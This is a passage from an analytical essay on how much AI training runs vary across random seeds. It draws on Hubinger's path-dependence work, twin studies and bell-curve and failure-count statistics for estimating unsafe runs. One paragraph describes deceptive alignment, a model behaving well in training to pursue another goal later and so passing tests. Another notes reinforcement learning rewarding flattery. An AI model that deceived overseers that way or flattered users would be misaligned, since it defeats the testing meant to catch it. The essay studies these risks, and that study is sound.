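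They distinguish two kinds of consistency: how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one, and how well one run predicts another. They leave open whether more of one means less of the other. It does in the simple models of development discussed earlier, where self-reinforcement made animals less alike but made each one's later behavior more predictable. If training works similarly, checking a model halfway through will be most informative when runs vary most, and developers could abandon a bad run early. When path dependence is low, so that runs end up alike, good behavior halfway through is less reassuring because a late change could remove it from every run.

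Hubinger finds evidence for both high and low path dependence. The BERT models suggest high path dependence, as does reinforcement learning, where the same setup may succeed in one run and learn almost nothing in the next. Grokking suggests low path dependence. A network trained on arithmetic performs poorly on new problems for a long time, then arrives at an exact general method, and whatever it learned before then seems to make no difference to the result.

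He also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that ordinary training is about as likely to produce a particular solution as choosing weights at random and counting only those that perform well. This suggests that the route taken in training matters little. Different runs could still reach different solutions, though. If networks with random weights that perform well behave in many different ways, trained networks will too, and the seed will determine which behavior a developer gets.

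Hubinger leaned "a little bit" toward low path dependence. A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* proposed a compromise in which path dependence is low for the loss but moderate to high for particular behaviors and internal representations. This fits the later seed experiments better. *Speculation on path dependance in large language models* also tentatively suggests that some aspects of a model depend on the training path much more than others.

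Other commenters disagreed about whether consistent results across seeds would rule out path dependence. One described a small network trained on toy data, where penalizing large weights for only the first 100 or so steps changed the boundary it drew between two categories for at least 5,000 further steps. Almost every random start could therefore lead to one result, while a minor change to the training recipe leads to another. A second commenter accepted this but did not think it should count as path dependence. In biological terms, changing the recipe tests for plasticity rather than noise, so a developer who finds that ten seeds give the same values has learned little about what a revised recipe will do.

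Reinforcement learning may amplify differences between training runs because a model's own behavior affects what it learns from next. If a model happens to try flattery early and gets a high reward, it will flatter more, which gives training more flattery to reinforce. The mice in the shared enclosure may have diverged in a similar way. One commenter expected this feedback to be the main source of safety-relevant path dependence in future systems. The evidence from language models is mixed so far, since adding reinforcement learning did not always widen the spread of political opinions between seeds.

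### What twin studies can and cannot add

Some writers on AI draw on twin studies to explain how learning systems acquire values. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, compares two accounts of how people acquire theirs. In one, children learn patterns of thought and behavior and keep them for life. In the other, which he favors, people keep learning. As they change jobs, move and meet new people, they try many ways of living and settle into those their inborn reward system makes most satisfying. Byrnes points out that the effects of parenting style fade when children grow up and that whole societies can change their opinions, but he accepts that regional accents and some childhood phobias persist.

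Byrnes is writing about people, but his account implies that AI training could also gradually erase the effects of early accidents. Runs that share a reward should converge if each tries enough different behaviors, but reinforcement learning cannot reward behavior that a model never tries. A commenter on the post argues that even if a person could in principle move from any pattern of life to any other, the change might take longer than a lifetime. Training runs are also finite, and once training ends and the weights are fixed, a model keeps whatever patterns it has, which is closer to the account Byrnes rejects.

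Twin data also support convergence less than they seem to. In the discussion of Geoffrey Miller's essay *The heritability of human values*, Byrnes says his own account explains why the heritability of behavior rises with age, since people with similar reward systems gradually find similar ways of living. But heritability can rise while identical twins become less alike. Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.60 in childhood and fraternal twins at 0.40, and the correlations later fall to 0.55 and 0.30. By the formulas for twin studies, heritability rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and the non-shared part of the variation rises from 0.40 to 0.45. Polderman and colleagues found that identical twins do resemble each other less after adolescence.

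In the same discussion, Quintin Pope, one of the researchers whose theory Miller was criticizing, estimates that genes explain about half of the variance in a typical trait, values included. Heritability compares people who have different genes, so this estimate does not imply that a recipe fixes about half of a model's values. Runs of one recipe have no such differences, so all the variation between them comes from chance, whether it is large or negligible. For safety, the absolute size of that variation matters, as does how close it brings any run to unacceptable behavior.

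### From spread to failure

Suppose a test measures how reliably a model rejects rogue behavior, and developers consider any score below 50 unsafe. If the scores of repeated runs follow a bell curve, the share of unsafe runs depends on the distance between the average and the threshold, measured in standard deviations:

share of unsafe runs = Φ((threshold − average) ÷ standard deviation)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. With an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 5, the threshold is two standard deviations below the average, so 2.3 percent of runs are unsafe.

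| Average score | Standard deviation 2.5 | Standard deviation 5 | Standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 60 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 65 | Under 0.0001% | 0.13% | 6.7% |

With an average of 60 and a safety threshold of 50, doubling the standard deviation from 2.5 to 5 makes unsafe runs about 700 times as common, although a typical run is no worse. Raising the average by 5 points offsets much of the increase. Even if runs are broadly alike, as the argument from the body plan predicts, the remaining variation could matter if the average is close to the threshold. If the average is well above it, the differences that the argument from individuality predicts may be harmless. If the average is below 50, more variation makes a safe run more likely.

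### What a few runs can show

A few runs give only an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. The three models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained with different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of reasoning in Greek. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, but the 95 percent interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7.

The interval is calculated from the squared distances of the three scores from their average, which add up to about 38.5. If the scores come from a bell curve, dividing this sum by the true variance gives a number between 0.051 and 7.38 in 95 percent of such experiments. The true variance should therefore lie between 38.5 ÷ 7.38 and 38.5 ÷ 0.051, and the square roots of these two values are the ends of the interval.

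These scores measure accuracy, so they aren't direct evidence about values. But a safety test with the same spread would leave developers very uncertain about how many runs are unsafe. If the average is known to be 60 and the safety threshold is 50, a standard deviation of 4.4 implies that 1.2 percent of runs are unsafe. That share is about 1 in 150,000 at the lower end of the interval for the standard deviation and 36 percent at the upper end. Thirty runs with the same measured spread would narrow the interval to between 3.5 and 5.9 points, and the share of unsafe runs to between 0.2 and 4.5 percent.

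Comparing two recipes takes many seeds for the same reason. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe for a 90 percent chance of detecting their largest difference in accuracy, 6.3 points, and about 40 seeds per recipe for a difference of 3.2 points. They didn't have the resources to run that many seeds in either case.

The bell curve may also be the wrong shape. Two of the three runs scored almost the same and the third did much worse, which looks more like an occasional collapse than ordinary scatter. Hebbar and Hubinger distinguish a continuous spectrum of outcomes from a few discrete clusters. Suppose 95 percent of runs score close to 62 on the safety test and the other 5 percent score close to 22. A developer who trains three models has an 86 percent chance (0.95³) of seeing only good ones. A bell curve fitted to their closely grouped scores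 would make a score near 22 seem almost impossible, even though one run in 20 scores that low.

Counting failures avoids any assumption about the shape. If a fraction p of runs is unsafe, the probability that n independent runs are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that reduces this probability to 5 percent, and unless n is very small it is roughly

upper bound on failure rate = 3 ÷ n

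After 30 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 10 percent. Lowering this bound to 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a failure. With only three runs, the approximation is inaccurate, but the exact formula gives a bound of 63 percent.

The bound applies only to the kind of trial that n counts. Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied the same rule to the original model's 1,000 attempts, none of them in Greek, and concluded that it would reason in Greek at most 0.3 percent of the time. A thousand safe answers from one model would similarly put an upper bound on how often that model misbehaves on such questions, but they would count as a single run when estimating how often the recipe produces an unsafe model.

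The rule also assumes that the test detects every unsafe run. If it detects only half, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ n. Hubinger is most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because this helps it pursue another goal later. Such a model would behave the same in training as one that had the intended values, so a long series of apparent successes would not rule out deceptive alignment.

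### Copying, selecting and keeping a run

Genetically identical animals each develop separately, so their chance deviations largely cancel out in the average of a large group. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 5, the average of 10,000 independently developed individuals will have a standard deviation of 0.05. But AI developers usually train one model and give copies to all its users. The copies share the same deviation, so their average score varies between training runs as much as a single model's does.

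At the 2.3 percent failure rate from the earlier example, about 230 of 10,000 independently trained models would be unsafe. If all 10,000 were copies of one model, probably none would be unsafe, but there is a 2.3 percent chance that all would be. The expected number of unsafe models is the same in both cases, but copying is worse if the models could do more harm together than separately or if users rely on some models to catch the mistakes of others.

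Developers can reduce that chance by training several models and discarding the bad ones. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose* cites the ability to "run many controlled experiments" as one reason AI should be easier to align than people. A test that catches 90 percent of unsafe runs and passes every safe one would reduce the unsafe share from 2.3 percent of all runs to about 0.2 percent of those that pass. But selection only helps if some runs are safer than others. If every run of a recipe were unsafe, a developer who kept training until a model passed the same test would need ten attempts on average and would end up with an unsafe model.

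Picking the highest score has a similar limitation. If the runs' true levels average 60 with a standard deviation of 5, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average and should score about 68 on a perfect test. If only half the variance in scores reflects real differences between runs, the winning score will be about 71 but the model's true level only about 65, because the winner usually had some luck in the test as well. Developers need to test the chosen model again on new questions to find out how good it is.

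Once developers have a good model, they can copy it exactly. A breeder cannot do this with a fruit fly that prefers to turn left, because its offspring do not inherit the preference. Copying a model's weights preserves the results of every chance event in its training. But further fine-tuning can change the model's values, and a successor trained from new starting weights may differ even if the recipe is identical. Continuing from the old weights should preserve more, since models from one pretraining run had more similar refusal patterns than models from separate runs. Developers would still have to repeat their tests after each update.
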